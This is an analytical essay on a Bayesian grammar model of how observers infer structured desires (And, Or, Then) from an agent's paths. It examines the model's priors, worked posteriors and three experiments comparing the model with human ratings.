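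A person might want tea or coffee, then a scone or toast. Each side of *Then* has two intentions, and *Then* combines them into four: tea then a scone, tea then toast, coffee then a scone, and coffee then toast. In general, *Or* adds the numbers of intentions on its two sides, and *Then* multiplies them.

And needs no rule of its own, because Velez-Ginorio defines it using the other two operators:

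(And d₁ d₂) → (Or (Then d₁ d₂) (Then d₂ d₁))

For coffee and milk, this gives either coffee then milk or milk then coffee. Applying Act's rules to the whole breakfast desire produces the same three intentions as before.

### Compositional intentions

One reason to write exact rules is to settle whether desires are compositional. An expression is compositional if its meaning depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Someone who understands "tea", "scone" and "then" can understand "tea, then a scone, then tea again" without having seen it before. Whether desires are compositional in this sense depends on what their meanings are.

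Velez-Ginorio first considers defining the meaning of a desire as the actions it produces, but the actions for a compound desire are not always a combination of the actions for its parts. In his example, a person stands in the bottom left corner of a square room, with one object in the top left corner and another in the top right. If she wants only the first object, she takes two steps up. If she wants only the second, she takes two diagonal steps straight to it. If she wants the first and then the second, she takes two steps up and two to the right, and the steps to the right appear in neither of the simpler plans.

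The problem does not arise if the meaning is a list of intentions. The first desire has the intention [first object], the second has [second object], and Then joins them to make [first object, second object]. This works in any room because the list doesn't specify where the objects are. Desires in Act are therefore compositional with respect to intentions but not actions.

The example alone does not quite rule out actions as the meanings of desires, because it fixes where the person starts. If a desire meant a complete set of directions, giving the best step from every square, the directions to the second object would include the steps to the right from the top left corner. "The first and then the second" would mean following one set of directions to the first object and then following the other.

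Choices cause a problem even for complete directions. Suppose tea is 2 steps to a man's left, coffee is 3 steps to his right, and a scone is 1 step beyond the coffee. If he wants only tea or coffee, he will usually take the tea, because it is closer. If he wants tea or coffee and then a scone, going to the tea first takes 2 + 6 = 8 steps and going to the coffee first takes 3 + 1 = 4, so he will usually take the coffee. The best way to satisfy "tea or coffee" depends on what comes after it, so directions to the tea cannot simply become the first part of the larger plan. A list of intentions avoids this problem because it keeps both options, and their total steps can be compared once the whole desire is known.

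### The order that And leaves out

Act's definition of And works for two objects, but it is too narrow when one side contains a sequence. In the first experiment of his thesis, Velez-Ginorio asked participants to rate several desires, one of which was "B and (A then C)". By the definition, this becomes

(Or (Then B (Then A C)) (Then (Then A C) B))

which has two intentions, B-A-C and A-C-B. But A-B-C also meets both requirements in the ordinary sense of "and". The person gets B, and she gets A before C. Act omits this order because its And finishes everything on one side before starting the other.

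People often interleave errands in this way. Suppose a woman wants to buy bread, and also to withdraw cash and then pay a mechanic with it. Walking down her street, she reaches the cash machine after one minute, the bakery after two and the garage after three. The natural plan is to stop at each in turn, which takes three minutes of walking. Going to the cash machine, the garage and back to the bakery takes four. Going to the bakery first, back to the cash machine and then to the garage takes five.

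When all three orders are available and τ is 1, softmax choice gives the natural plan a probability of about two thirds. In Act, its probability is zero because it is not on the list of intentions. An observer using Act who saw her make the three stops in turn would have to rule out her actual desire.

Act also omits some orders when the desire is for three or more objects in any order. Because And takes two desires at a time, a desire for A, B and C has to be nested, as in (And A (And B C)). Under Act's definition, A then comes either before both of the others or after both, which allows four orders and omits B-A-C and C-A-B. For five objects joined one at a time, Act allows only 16 of the 120 possible orders.

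The thesis's definition may differ here from the one in the original model. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues describe the intentions as all the ordered sequences of subgoals that satisfy the desire. These would include A-B-C on the ordinary reading of "and". But their paper gives no formal rule for And, and its breakfast example fits both readings.

Act would be easy to correct with a new rule for And that merges each intention on the left with each one on the right in every way that preserves the order within each. For B and A-C, this would give all three sequences. Desires would still be compositional with respect to intentions, because the rule uses only the two lists of intentions. Without a new rule, Act can still represent the full desire by listing the three orders with Or, but the expression is much longer, so the simplicity prior makes it less probable.

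### Other operators

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues suggest that people probably also use other operators, such as If, Any and Not. Wanting an umbrella if it is raining requires If, because what would satisfy the person depends on the weather as well as on what she does. Or can express a desire for any pastry in a shop by listing every pastry, but the same simple desire would then need a longer expression in a shop with more pastries.

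The 2017 grammar cannot express "not" because its intentions list only places to reach. For example, a man on a diet may want to get to his office without passing the bakery. A planner could handle this by penalizing the bakery's square, but none of the three operators can express such a penalty.

The grammar also cannot represent time limits. The language that Bacchus and colleagues developed can reward an agent for bringing coffee within a certain number of steps of a request, and can give a larger reward for bringing it sooner. It can also reward an agent for keeping something true, such as keeping the house warm. The grammar cannot express that kind of goal, because And, Or and Then describe errands that come to an end.

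Velez-Ginorio and colleagues chose their three operators by common sense, and their main aim was to develop a framework that would work with any set of operators. They state that their results do not imply that people use only these operators when reasoning about desires, or even that these operators are central. It could be hard to tell which operators people use. Act, for example, has no separate And but still produces the same intentions for "coffee and milk". Two grammars that give a desire the same intentions make the same predictions about how a person with that desire will act, and can differ only in how probable they make the desire before the person does anything.

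## How the model reasons from an observed path to a desire

By Bayes' rule, the posterior of a desire D is proportional to P(path | D) × P(D), its likelihood times its prior. An observer can't see which intention the person chose, so to find the likelihood, the 2017 model sums over every intention I that would satisfy the desire:

P(path | D) = Σ P(path | I) × P(I | D)

P(I | D) is the probability that someone with desire D chooses intention I, and P(path | I) is the probability that someone with that intention takes the observed path. The model computes both with a softmax choice rule.

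The sum matters most when a path is unfinished. For example, a woman wants tea or coffee, and the tea is as far to her left as the coffee is to her right, so she chooses each half the time. She first steps left. If that step has a probability of 0.9 when she is going for the tea and 0.1 when she is going for the coffee, its likelihood under "tea or coffee" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Under "tea", it is 0.9. The step therefore favours "tea" by nearly two to one, although tea would satisfy both desires.

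Jara-Ettinger (2019), in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, describes this kind of inference as recovering both a person's reward function and the proposition that generated it. The proposition lets an observer predict her behaviour in another room, where particular squares would have different rewards.

### A worked example

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues discuss an agent who goes to A and then to C, which are equally near her starting point. The following calculation compares three desires that would explain this path: "A then C", "A and C", and "(A or B) then C". Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from their paper.

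Only one intention satisfies "A then C", so its probability is 1. Two intentions satisfy "A and C", one for each order, and both give the same net reward, so each has a probability of 0.5. Two intentions also satisfy "(A or B) then C", but going through B gives 2 units less net reward than going through A. With τ = 1, the probability of going through A is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

These figures are the likelihoods if a person who intends to visit A and then C always takes the observed path. If she had several equally short routes, all three likelihoods would fall by the same factor and the posteriors would not change, because each desire leads to this path through the same intention.

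The length of an expression is its number of operators plus its number of places, which gives 3, 3 and 5. With a prior proportional to exp(−2 × length), the longest desire starts out about 55 times less probable than either of the others. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, and rescaling so that the three results sum to one, gives these posteriors:

| Desire | Length | Likelihood | Posterior after one day | Posterior after two days | Prior-only model, either day |
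|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A then C | 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.495 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.495 |
| (A or B) then C | 5 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The agent takes the same path on the second day. The calculation squares each likelihood, which assumes that her desire has not changed and that she chooses her path afresh. If she only repeats the path out of habit, the second day is weaker evidence than the squared likelihoods imply.

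"A then C" has a higher posterior probability than "A and C" because the probabilities of a desire's intentions must sum to one, so the more behaviours a desire permits, the less probable each tends to be. Someone who wants A and C in either order would go to C first half the time, so going to A first every time becomes a less likely coincidence with each repetition. Each further repetition doubles the ratio of the posterior for "A then C" to that for "A and C", which is more than a thousand to one after ten days.

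An extra option matters less when it requires a longer route. "(A or B) then C" permits two intentions, just as "A and C" does, but the agent would seldom choose the one with the longer route, through B. Her path is therefore weak evidence against this desire, and its low posterior comes almost entirely from its prior. If the route through B were 10 units longer, her path would hardly be evidence against this desire. If the route through B were 2 units *shorter*, the likelihood would fall to 0.12, because an agent who didn't mind whether she visited A or B would usually have gone to B.

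The prior-only model keeps the grammar and the prior but replaces the likelihood with a test that gives 1 if the path satisfies the desire and 0 if it doesn't. All three desires pass on both days, so their posteriors depend only on the desires' lengths and don't change. They would change only if a path ruled out a desire. For instance, if the agent went to C first on the second day, both models would eliminate "A then C" and "(A or B) then C", leaving only "A and C" of the three.

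Costs have very little effect on the posteriors in this example. The two orders of A and C cost the same, so each has a probability of 0.5 at every value of τ. If the agent chose among her intentions at random, regardless of cost, the likelihood of the longest desire would fall from 0.88 to 0.5, but the posteriors after one day would still round to 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01. If people judge this case as the full model does, that is evidence that they consider the different ways of satisfying a desire, but not that they consider the cost of each.

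A second day with a different starting point would be more informative. Suppose the agent now starts closer to C, so that visiting C first would save her 2 units, and she still goes to A first. An agent who wanted both in either order would give up that saving only about 12 per cent of the time. If the likelihood of the longest desire stays at 0.88, the posterior of "A then C" rises to about 0.93, compared with 0.79 when she repeats the first day exactly.

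### What the prior penalizes

The 2017 paper describes the prior only as a penalty on the length of the expression, following Goodman and colleagues. In his thesis, Velez-Ginorio measures complexity by counting how many times the grammar's rules are used to build a desire. A single object takes one rule, a choice between two objects takes three, and "A, then B or C" takes five. The prior is then

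P(D) = λ exp(−λ × complexity)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The λ in front multiplies every prior equally, so it disappears when the posteriors are rescaled. The worked example uses a λ of 2.

This prior, a plain length penalty, is simpler than the one Goodman and colleagues used for concepts. Because they averaged over the possible probabilities of each grammar rule, their prior favours reusing the same feature. In their example with nine objects, changing the longer rule to use feature 1 twice and feature 2 never nearly tripled its prior, even though its length stayed the same. A plain length penalty gives "tea, then a scone, then tea" the same prior as "tea, then a scone, then milk".

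A plain length penalty also treats all operators alike. Goodman and colleagues point out that rule probabilities can penalise one kind of complexity more than another. For example, adding an alternative can reduce the prior more than adding a condition does. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues suggest that And, Or and Then may each need their own prior, depending on how complex each operator is and how often it helps to explain behaviour.

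Small changes to the priors or to how desires are counted would change the result of the worked example. If And had twice the prior of Then, "A and C" and "A then C" would be equally probable after one day. They would also tie if the model treated And(A, C) and And(C, A) as separate hypotheses and added their posteriors, since "A then C" can be written in only one order. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues report that their model favours the ordered desire after one day, so they presumably count each desire once and give the two operators equal priors.

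The model predicts that a second identical day doubles the odds in favour of the ordered desire, whatever the priors of And and Then. A test that compares people's judgments after one day and after two therefore depends less on the details of the prior than a test of which desire they prefer after one day.

### Which operators are basic

The length of an expression depends on which operators the grammar treats as primitives. In Act, And is shorthand for an expression built from Or and Then. If the prior counts the shorthand, "A and C" has a length of 3. If it counts the full expression,

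(Or (Then A C) (Then C A))

the length is 7, with three operators and four mentions of a place. With λ at 2, this makes the prior about 3,000 times lower.

After one day, the posteriors would then be about 98.4 per cent for "A then C", 1.6 per cent for "(A or B) then C" and 0.02 per cent for "A and C". An observer with this prior would hardly consider that the order might not matter until he saw the agent reverse it. The difference is even greater for three objects in any order, because (And A (And B C)) has a length of 5 as written and 19 when expanded, so its prior is more than a trillion times lower when expanded.

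The two versions of the grammar differ only in how readily an observer will attribute the desire "A and C" to someone, so choosing the primitives means making a claim about the observer's psychology. Velez-Ginorio acknowledges in his thesis that changing Act's syntax would change the priors and therefore the judgments it predicts. The comparison models in his experiments vary how a desire leads to actions but keep Act's syntax.

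The 2017 model evidently uses the shorter length for And. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues explain that their model ranks "A and C" above "(A or B) then C" because the second is more complex, but the second would not be more complex if And had its expanded length.

In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) argue that any set of primitives is a hypothesis that experiments can test, because people learn a concept more easily when they can express it briefly. For example, the rule "red or square, but not both" takes five operations when written with "and", "or" and "not", as "(red and not square) or (not red and square)". People who had a primitive for "one or the other but not both" would need only one operation, and should find this rule as easy to learn as "red or square". If people find it harder, they probably lack that primitive.

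A single operator, "not both", can build every rule that "and", "or" and "not" can express, so mathematical economy alone doesn't show which operators people treat as primitive. Piantadosi and colleagues taught people more than 100 concepts and compared how well different sets of primitives predicted their learning. A rich set of logical operations predicted people's inferences better than a minimal one. The researchers add that an adult's primitives need not be innate, because people may have built some of them earlier from simpler ones.

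These results make it plausible that people have a separate And for desires, even though Or and Then could replace it. But the participants were learning which objects belonged to a set, and objects in a set have no order. A separate experiment is needed to test whether And is as basic as Then in reasoning about desires. In it, people would see events in one order and judge whether the order mattered.

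### Searching an unlimited set of desires

Applying Bayes' rule exactly would require comparing every desire the grammar can generate, and there are infinitely many. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues use breadth-first search to list expressions from shortest to longest, up to a limit, and compute the posterior over this list as an approximation. In his thesis, Velez-Ginorio also stops at a chosen complexity, on the grounds that simple desires have most of the prior probability.

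The list grows quickly. The number of expressions of a given size is the number of ways to place the brackets, times the choices of operators and the choices of places. In a world with three places, the counts are:

| Places mentioned | Bracketings | Choices of operators | Choices of places | Raw expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 27 | 486 |
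| 4 | 5 | 27 | 81 | 10,935 |

Of the 27 expressions that mention two places, nine name the same place twice. Six of the other 18 repeat another expression with the two sides of an And or an Or swapped, which leaves 12 distinct desires involving two different places. Even without duplicates, the list grows as places and mentions are added. With ten places instead of three, there are 1,350,000 expressions with four mentions before duplicates are removed.

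This growth limits how weak the length penalty can be. The condition does not appear in the 2017 paper or the thesis, but a short derivation gives it. Let x stand for exp(−λ), the factor by which each added symbol reduces the prior, and let S be the sum of exp(−λ × length) over all expressions. An expression may be one of the three places, which together contribute 3x. Otherwise it is one of three operators applied to two smaller expressions, which together contribute 3x × S × S. The sum must therefore satisfy

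S = 3x + 3xS²

This equation has a real solution only if 36x² is at most 1, so x can be at most 1/6 and λ must be at least ln 6, or about 1.79. With a weaker penalty, the number of expressions grows faster than their priors shrink, and the sum is infinite. If λ is 1, for example, the expressions with four mentions have about 1.7 times as much total prior as all the shorter ones together. The posterior would then depend heavily on where the search stopped.

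By the same argument, λ must be at least half the logarithm of 4*km* for *k* places and *m* operators. A λ of 2 is large enough with three operators and up to four places, but not with five places, so a length penalty chosen for a small map may not work for a larger one.

A similar condition applies when the prior comes from the probabilities of the grammar's rules. Again as a derivation for this grammar, suppose that each D becomes a place with probability *p*, and otherwise becomes an operator with two new D's. Let *q* be the probability that this process ever ends. It can end at once, or it can branch into two parts that must both end:

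q = p + (1 − p)q²

The solutions are 1 and *p* / (1 − *p*), and the smaller is the probability that the process ends. The process is therefore certain to end only if *p* is at least one half. *Estimation of Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* (Chi and Geman, 1998) derives the same limit for the simpler grammar in which A becomes either AA or a single letter.

With two places, three operators and all five rules equally likely, *p* is 0.4, and a third of the derivations never end. With three places, each of the six rules has probability 1/6, and *p* is 0.5. Each symbol then reduces the prior by a factor of 6, which is also the weakest length penalty that the first derivation allows. The process is certain to end, but the desires it produces have infinite average length. Raising *p* to 0.75 reduces the average to 1.5 places.

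Chi and Geman also prove that the problem can't arise if researchers estimate the rule probabilities by counting how often each rule occurs in a sample of finished expressions. In the grammar of desires, for example, every finished desire mentions one more place than it has operators, so places always account for more than half of the rules used. If psychologists set the rule probabilities by counting the rules used in descriptions of people's actual desires, the grammar would be certain to produce finite desires.

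How much the search misses depends on the strength of the penalty. With three places and a λ of 2, the expressions with up to four mentions hold about 98 per cent of the total prior. At the minimum λ of ln 6, they hold 73 per cent. Stopping early does not affect the ratio between the posteriors of any two desires on the list, so a comparison among three short desires is safe. But the right desire may be missing from the list. If someone makes five separate stops and the search covers only desires with up to four mentions, every desire on the list has a likelihood of zero, and the model cannot explain what she did.

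Velez-Ginorio mentions sampling as an alternative to listing every expression. A sampler spends most of its time on probable expressions but can occasionally reach a long one. Goodman and colleagues used sampling to approximate their model of concepts, drawing 30,000 samples in each run and averaging five runs for most results. Later work on goals, including *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), also avoids enumeration by testing a limited set of proposals.

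People presumably don't weigh thousands of desires when they watch someone cross a room. Goodman and colleagues suggest that each learner holds only one hypothesis, or a few, drawn at random according to their posterior probabilities. In the worked example, about 66 observers in 100 would think the agent wants A then C, 33 would think she wants both in either order, and one would think she would have accepted B. Their average judgment would match the model's posterior even though none of them had calculated it, so averages alone can't show whether each observer considers many desires or only one.

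## Three experiments comparing the model with human judgments, 2017 to 2021

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues tested their model by showing people an agent's route across a small map and asking what the agent wanted. They published one experiment in 2017, and Velez-Ginorio described three in his 2021 thesis. Each experiment also included a simpler model without part of the full calculation. If the simpler model fits people's answers less well, the missing part probably matters to how people reason.

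### Complete paths

The 2017 experiment had 33 participants in the United States, aged 20 to 61. The researchers recruited them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for short paid tasks. Each participant saw 19 pictures of an agent travelling to one or more of three places, labelled A, B and C. A, at the top left of the map, and C, at the bottom right, were the same distance from the agent's starting point, and B was farther away. Eight pictures showed a single day and 11 showed two days.

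To generate these displays, the researchers listed every efficient path to one, two or three of the places in a single day. There are 15 such paths, counting different orders separately. Three visit one place, six visit two and six visit all three. Because A and C are equally near the start, nearly every path has a mirror image in which A and C are swapped. Keeping one path from each mirrored pair leaves eight displays.

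For the two-day stimuli, the researchers began with the nine paths to one or two places. Pairing one-place paths with each other and two-place paths with each other gave 27 pairs. They removed ten pairs that violated the principle of rational action, five that were rotations or reflections of others, and two that only one desire could explain. They then restored one of these last two to check that the model could find the only plausible answer, leaving 11 pairs.

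A pair violates the principle if, for example, the agent walks to B on one day and to A on the next. The map stays the same, and the researchers assumed that the agent's desire does too. If the agent would have been content with A, the longer walk to B was unnecessary. Removing such pairs is reasonable when the model assumes efficient agents, but the experiment therefore did not test what people conclude from behaviour that no simple desire explains well.

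Participants saw three possible desires beside each picture and rated how strongly they believed that the agent had each one, from 0 ("definitely not") through 5 ("maybe") to 10 ("definitely"). The researchers used the three desires to which the full model gave the highest posterior probabilities and translated them into English. To check the wording, they asked two coders who had not seen the original expressions to translate the English back into the model's notation. Both coders recovered the original expression every time.

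The full model's predictions correlated at 0.92 with participants' ratings (95 per cent confidence interval 0.86 to 0.95). The predictions of the prior-only model, which uses only the length of a desire's expression and whether the path satisfies the desire, correlated at 0.80 (0.69 to 0.88). The researchers estimated the difference at 0.11, with an interval from 0.009 to 0.18.

Based on the squared correlations, the full model accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation in ratings and the prior-only model for about 64 per cent. Much of the fit therefore comes from ruling out desires that the path doesn't satisfy and preferring short ones among the rest. The planner improves the fit, but the true improvement could be very small because the lower end of the interval is close to zero.

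Individual displays are more informative than the overall correlation. In one display, the agent goes to A and then to C, and the options are "A then C", "A and C" and "(A or B) then C". Participants favoured "A then C" over "A and C", as the full model does in the worked example. The prior-only model rates the two equally.

In another display, the agent takes this same path on both days. Participants were more confident that the order mattered after two days than after one, and the full model also gave this a higher probability. The prior-only model's predictions did not change. This comparison is especially useful because the three desires are the same in both displays, so the wording and complexity of "A and C" can't explain the change in participants' judgments.

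Neither display shows that people consider the cost of a route, because both orders cost the same. The prior-only model leaves out both the number of ways to satisfy a desire and the cost of each way. A display in which the agent visits only A can separate these two factors. The options in the thesis were "A", "A or B" and "A or C". An agent who would accept A or C should go to A half the time, while one who would accept A or B should go to A more often, because B is farther. The full model therefore rates "A or B" above "A or C", while a model that counted the alternatives but left out their costs would rate them equally. One correlation across all 19 displays cannot show how much of the full model's advantage comes from each factor.

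### Two accounts of the first experiment

The first experiment in the thesis has the same size and design as the published one, with 33 participants from Mechanical Turk, eight one-day displays and 11 two-day displays. Velez-Ginorio reports a correlation of 0.91 for the full model (0.87 to 0.93) and 0.71 for the prior-only model (0.59 to 0.80). The full model's correlation is almost the same as in the published experiment, but the difference between the two models is 0.20 instead of 0.11.

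The two accounts also differ on how the researchers chose the options. According to the 2017 paper, they took the full model's top three desires. According to the thesis, they took the top three from each model, removed duplicates by keeping the higher of the two probabilities, and used the three most probable that remained. Velez-Ginorio writes that they did this to avoid options that favoured his model. The options for the display in which the agent goes to A and then C are the same in both accounts.

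How the options are selected matters because the two models' ratings differ most for desires that are short but would make the agent's path surprising. The prior-only model rates these desires highly and the full model does not, so participants' ratings of them would be evidence for one model over the other. If the options come only from the full model's list, participants may never rate these desires. Selecting from both models' lists makes them more likely to appear.

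Velez-Ginorio does not explain how the experiment in the thesis relates to the published one, so the thesis's figures should not count as a replication. The safer reading is that the full model's correlation is a little above 0.9 in both accounts and the prior-only model's is between 0.7 and 0.8.

### Unfinished paths

In the thesis's second experiment, 30 people judged an agent who had not yet finished its path. The experiment used 16 displays in eight pairs. Each pair showed a path to the same place or places on two maps, one with a wall in the middle and one without.

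To make the displays, Velez-Ginorio listed the efficient paths on both maps and cut each one off a third, half or two thirds of the way along its last leg. He kept the versions that changed his model's predictions. When several changed them in the same way, he kept only the shortest. He then kept only the pairs for which the model's top three desires differed between the maps. These rules make the displays difficult, because participants see as little of the path as possible. They also favor cases where the layout matters according to the model.

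The prior-only model cannot handle unfinished paths. If somebody is one step from the tea, the model gives a desire for tea zero probability because her path hasn't satisfied it yet. Velez-Ginorio replaced it with the cost-blind model, which rules out a desire if the agent has already done something that isn't part of that desire. For example, an agent who has visited A and is halfway to B cannot have wanted only B. For the remaining desires, the cost-blind model uses the full model's likelihood with a very large τ, so an agent is no more likely to take a short route than a long one.

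The full model's correlation with the ratings was 0.96 (0.94 to 0.97), and the cost-blind model's was 0.50 (0.37 to 0.64). The intervals are far apart, unlike those in the 2017 experiment.

In one display, the agent visits B and then goes part of the way to C. The options are "B then C", "B then A" and "B then C then A". Participants and the full model both rated "B then A" very unlikely, because the steps towards C would be a poor way to reach A. The cost-blind model rated it much more likely.

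Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has taken two steps since leaving B, and that each step has a probability of 0.8 if the agent is going to C and 0.1 if it is going to A. The likelihoods are then 0.64 and 0.01. The desires "B then C" and "B then A" are equally long, so the full model makes "B then C" 64 times as probable as "B then A". The cost-blind model gives them equal probability because it treats each step as equally likely whatever the destination. In either model, only the length penalty separates "B then C" from "B then C then A", because the next destination is C in both.

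This experiment isolates the effect of cost better than the 2017 experiment did, because the cost-blind model still tracks which subgoals the agent has reached and in what order. But the cost-blind model's low correlation partly reflects the choice of displays. In four of the 16, the options were A, B and C, which have equal priors, so the model rates them equally likely until the agent reaches one. Almost any rule that used the agent's direction would have done better.

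One such rule would list the places the agent has visited, in order, and add the place it seems to be heading for. In the display described above, this gives "B then C" without a planner. Baker and colleagues found in 2009 that a rule based only on the last movement fitted judgments of the current goal nearly as well as their best planning model. Neither comparison model in the thesis is a rule of this kind. The walls make it less likely that direction alone explains the fit, since an agent going round a wall may have to walk away from its destination. Still, a direct comparison with such a rule would be more convincing than outperforming a model that ignores direction.

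### A factory's maintenance procedure

In the third experiment, 30 people saw the same kind of display, this time with an agent visiting machines in a factory. They judged how to maintain the factory instead of what the agent wanted. A possible answer was "go to either machine A or machine B". Nine of the 20 displays showed one event and 11 showed two. The two events took place in different rooms, with some of the machines and starting positions switched.

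The second event is more informative when the layout changes. Suppose the agent services B and then A in a room where B is nearer. The procedure may require that order, or the agent may only have been saving steps. If the agent also goes to B first in a room where A is nearer, saving steps no longer explains the order.

The full model needed no changes for this task, because an expression such as "B then A" can describe a procedure the world requires as well as an order someone wants. Its correlation with the ratings was again 0.96 (0.94 to 0.98). The cost-blind model's correlation was 0.06 (−0.11 to 0.21), which is not reliably different from zero.

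Velez-Ginorio singles out a display in which the agent goes to B and then to A. The options were "B then A", "B then A then C" and "B then C". Participants and the full model both allowed for the possibility that the agent still had to visit C. The cost-blind model underrated "B then A then C", which he attributes to its reliance on the length penalty. He adds that in one room the agent took a longer path to reach B first, and that a model without costs cannot use this as evidence that the order matters.

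The results of all the experiments are:

| Experiment | People | Displays | Full model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete paths, 2017 paper | 33 | 19 | 0.92 | Prior-only: 0.80 |
| Complete paths, 2021 thesis | 33 | 19 | 0.91 | Prior-only: 0.71 |
| Unfinished paths, 2021 thesis | 30 | 16 | 0.96 | Cost-blind: 0.50 |
| Factory procedure, 2021 thesis | 30 | 20 | 0.96 | Cost-blind: 0.06 |

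The experiments used different displays and two different comparison models, so the comparison models' decline from 0.80 to 0.06 does not mean that cost became steadily more important to people. A complete path rules out many desires by itself, so even a model without a planner can do well. An unfinished path rules out fewer, and a model that ignores costs has little besides the length of each expression to distinguish the desires that remain.

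### The grammar in the comparison models

Both comparison models keep the grammar and the simplicity prior and change only how a desire leads to actions. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people consider efficiency when they judge desires with several parts, which earlier experiments had shown only for simpler goals. They are much weaker evidence that people generate those desires with a grammar, because both comparison models also have one.

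Replacing the grammar with a flat list of the same desires and priors would not change the model's correlation with people's ratings, because Bayes' rule would give exactly the same posteriors. Each row of the list would give one desire, its prior probability and the intentions that satisfy it. The row for "A and C" would contain A-C and C-A, and the row for "A then C" would contain only A-C. The list would not record that the two desires share parts, or that And and Then are operators.

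The list could be short. The 57 options in the thesis's first experiment include only about three dozen different desires, because many desires appear with more than one display. A list of only these desires would preserve the ratio between any two options in a display.

The grammar does have an advantage over the list because it derives every prior from the length of the expression and a single number, λ, while the list needs a separate number for each desire. If such a simple rule predicts which desires people find more believable, that is some evidence for the grammar. But a longer expression usually needs a longer English sentence, and the experiments did not vary the two lengths separately. Participants may have given "the agent wants A or B, and then C" a low rating because the sentence is complicated, whether or not they represent desires as expressions in a grammar.

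Abel and Ho (2026) offer a way to describe this problem in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. The syntax of a goal is its parts and how they combine. Its semantics is its meaning, which they mostly treat as a preference among ways of behaving. Two goals can differ in syntax and have nearly the same meaning. In their example, someone who wants to eat out less could instead adopt the goal of cooking at home more.

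Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards on the way to a long-term goal, provides a more exact case. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also aims to beat the previous day's time. If each improvement earns a reward and getting slower carries no penalty, the runner earns the most by repeatedly slowing down and improving again. If getting slower carries a matching penalty, the best behaviour is the same as with the original goal alone, so an observer who sees only that behaviour cannot tell whether the runner has the extra rewards and penalties.

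Ratings can show which behaviours people think a desire permits and how plausible they find the desire, but they too cannot identify its internal form, because many forms could produce the same ratings. Abel and Ho suggest that form matters in other ways, such as how easy a goal is to plan for. Cooking at home is easier to plan for than eating out less, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Evidence about form could therefore come from how quickly people understand a desire, which mistakes they make and how well they extend it to new cases.

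Velez-Ginorio recognises that his alternative models vary only the semantics of Act and keep its syntax the same. He counts the planner as part of the semantics, so the experiments tested how desires lead to actions.

Later summaries do not always distinguish how people judge others' goals from how those goals are structured. *Causality in the human niche* (2025), a paper on what machine learning could take from human causal reasoning, cites the 2017 result as showing that the model "captures much of how humans infer each others' goals". That fairly describes the correlations, at least for small maps. The paper then recommends writing reward functions compositionally when a machine learns from human demonstrations, so that they match the structure of human goals. This may be good engineering advice, but the experiments did not test whether human goals have that structure, because they measured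 only observers' judgments about a cartoon agent.

### Ratings of supplied options

Participants never had to come up with a desire themselves. This is a serious limitation for a theory whose main appeal is that a grammar can produce endlessly many desires. A person might agree that "(A or B) then C" is possible when they see it written down, but never have thought of it while watching the agent. The experiments test how people evaluate hypotheses, but not how they generate them, which the grammar is also supposed to explain.

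The options may also have changed what participants noticed. Somebody who reads "A then C" next to "A and C" learns that order might matter, even if she had not been thinking about it. The increase in confidence after a second identical day is harder to explain this way, since the same options appeared after one day. But the options could explain why participants distinguished the two desires at all.

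Participants may have understood the English differently from the coders, even though the coders agreed perfectly with each other. The coders had to pick the matching expression in a notation they knew, which had a limited set of operators. Ordinary readers have no such notation, and in everyday English "he wants to go to the bank and the bakery" can suggest that order without stating it. If some participants read "and" this way, their ratings of "A and C" were partly ratings of "A then C". Asking them which routes would satisfy each description would have revealed this.

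*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* describes a free-response experiment in which 100 people watched someone stack lettered blocks and typed guesses at the word the person was spelling. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the available blocks could spell. Participants could add or delete guesses as more blocks moved. Each correct word earned them a bonus that shrank with the number of guesses they had listed, which discouraged them from typing every word they could think of.

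A version for structured desires could ask people to describe in their own words what the agent wants. Coders would translate these descriptions into expressions, as they did in 2017, but the sentences would be the participants' own. If people often wrote "she wants A, and then either B or C", that would be direct evidence that they produce such structures. If they mostly wrote "she wants to go to A and B", the longer desires in the model's list would have less support, even if people rated them sensibly. Descriptions could understate what people consider, because writing out an unlikely alternative takes effort. Combining the descriptions with predictions of the agent's next route would help.

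The block-stacking experiment also measured how well people's answers agreed with one another. The researchers repeatedly split the participants into two halves and compared their guesses, using a score that is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. The two halves scored 0.44 against each other and the best model scored 0.35 against people, so the model could still be improved. The three experiments on structured desires report no comparable measure of agreement between participants. A correlation of 0.96 leaves little variation unexplained, but without knowing how well one half of the participants would predict the other, it is hard to tell whether the 2017 model, with its correlation of 0.92, misses something systematic.

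The block-stacking study used its own score instead of the correlation coefficient because correlation can make two sets of probabilities look similar when they only share many zeros. Ratings of three leading candidates contain fewer zeros than guesses among hundreds of words, so the problem is milder here. But correlation also ignores scale. A model that gives three desires probabilities of 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01 correlates well with people who rate them 9, 6 and 3, even though the ratings give the least likely desire far more relative weight than the model does.

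### Three places and three operators

All the experiments used three places, which keeps the number of desires manageable but leaves much of the grammar's range untested. The longest options in the first experiment refer to places four times, as in "(A and C) or (B then A)". Davidson (2025) studies more elaborate goals and groups the 2017 model with others that focus on much simpler ones, such as reaching one or more locations.

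Velez-Ginorio and colleagues also tested only three operators and assumed that the agent knew the whole map. They acknowledge that in more realistic cases the agent may be ignorant or mistaken, and suggest that the agent's beliefs may have structure too, as when somebody thinks that her laptop is in her backpack or at home. If she checks the backpack and then goes home, an observer who assumes full knowledge might conclude that she wanted to visit both places in that order, when she only wanted her laptop and wasn't sure where it was.

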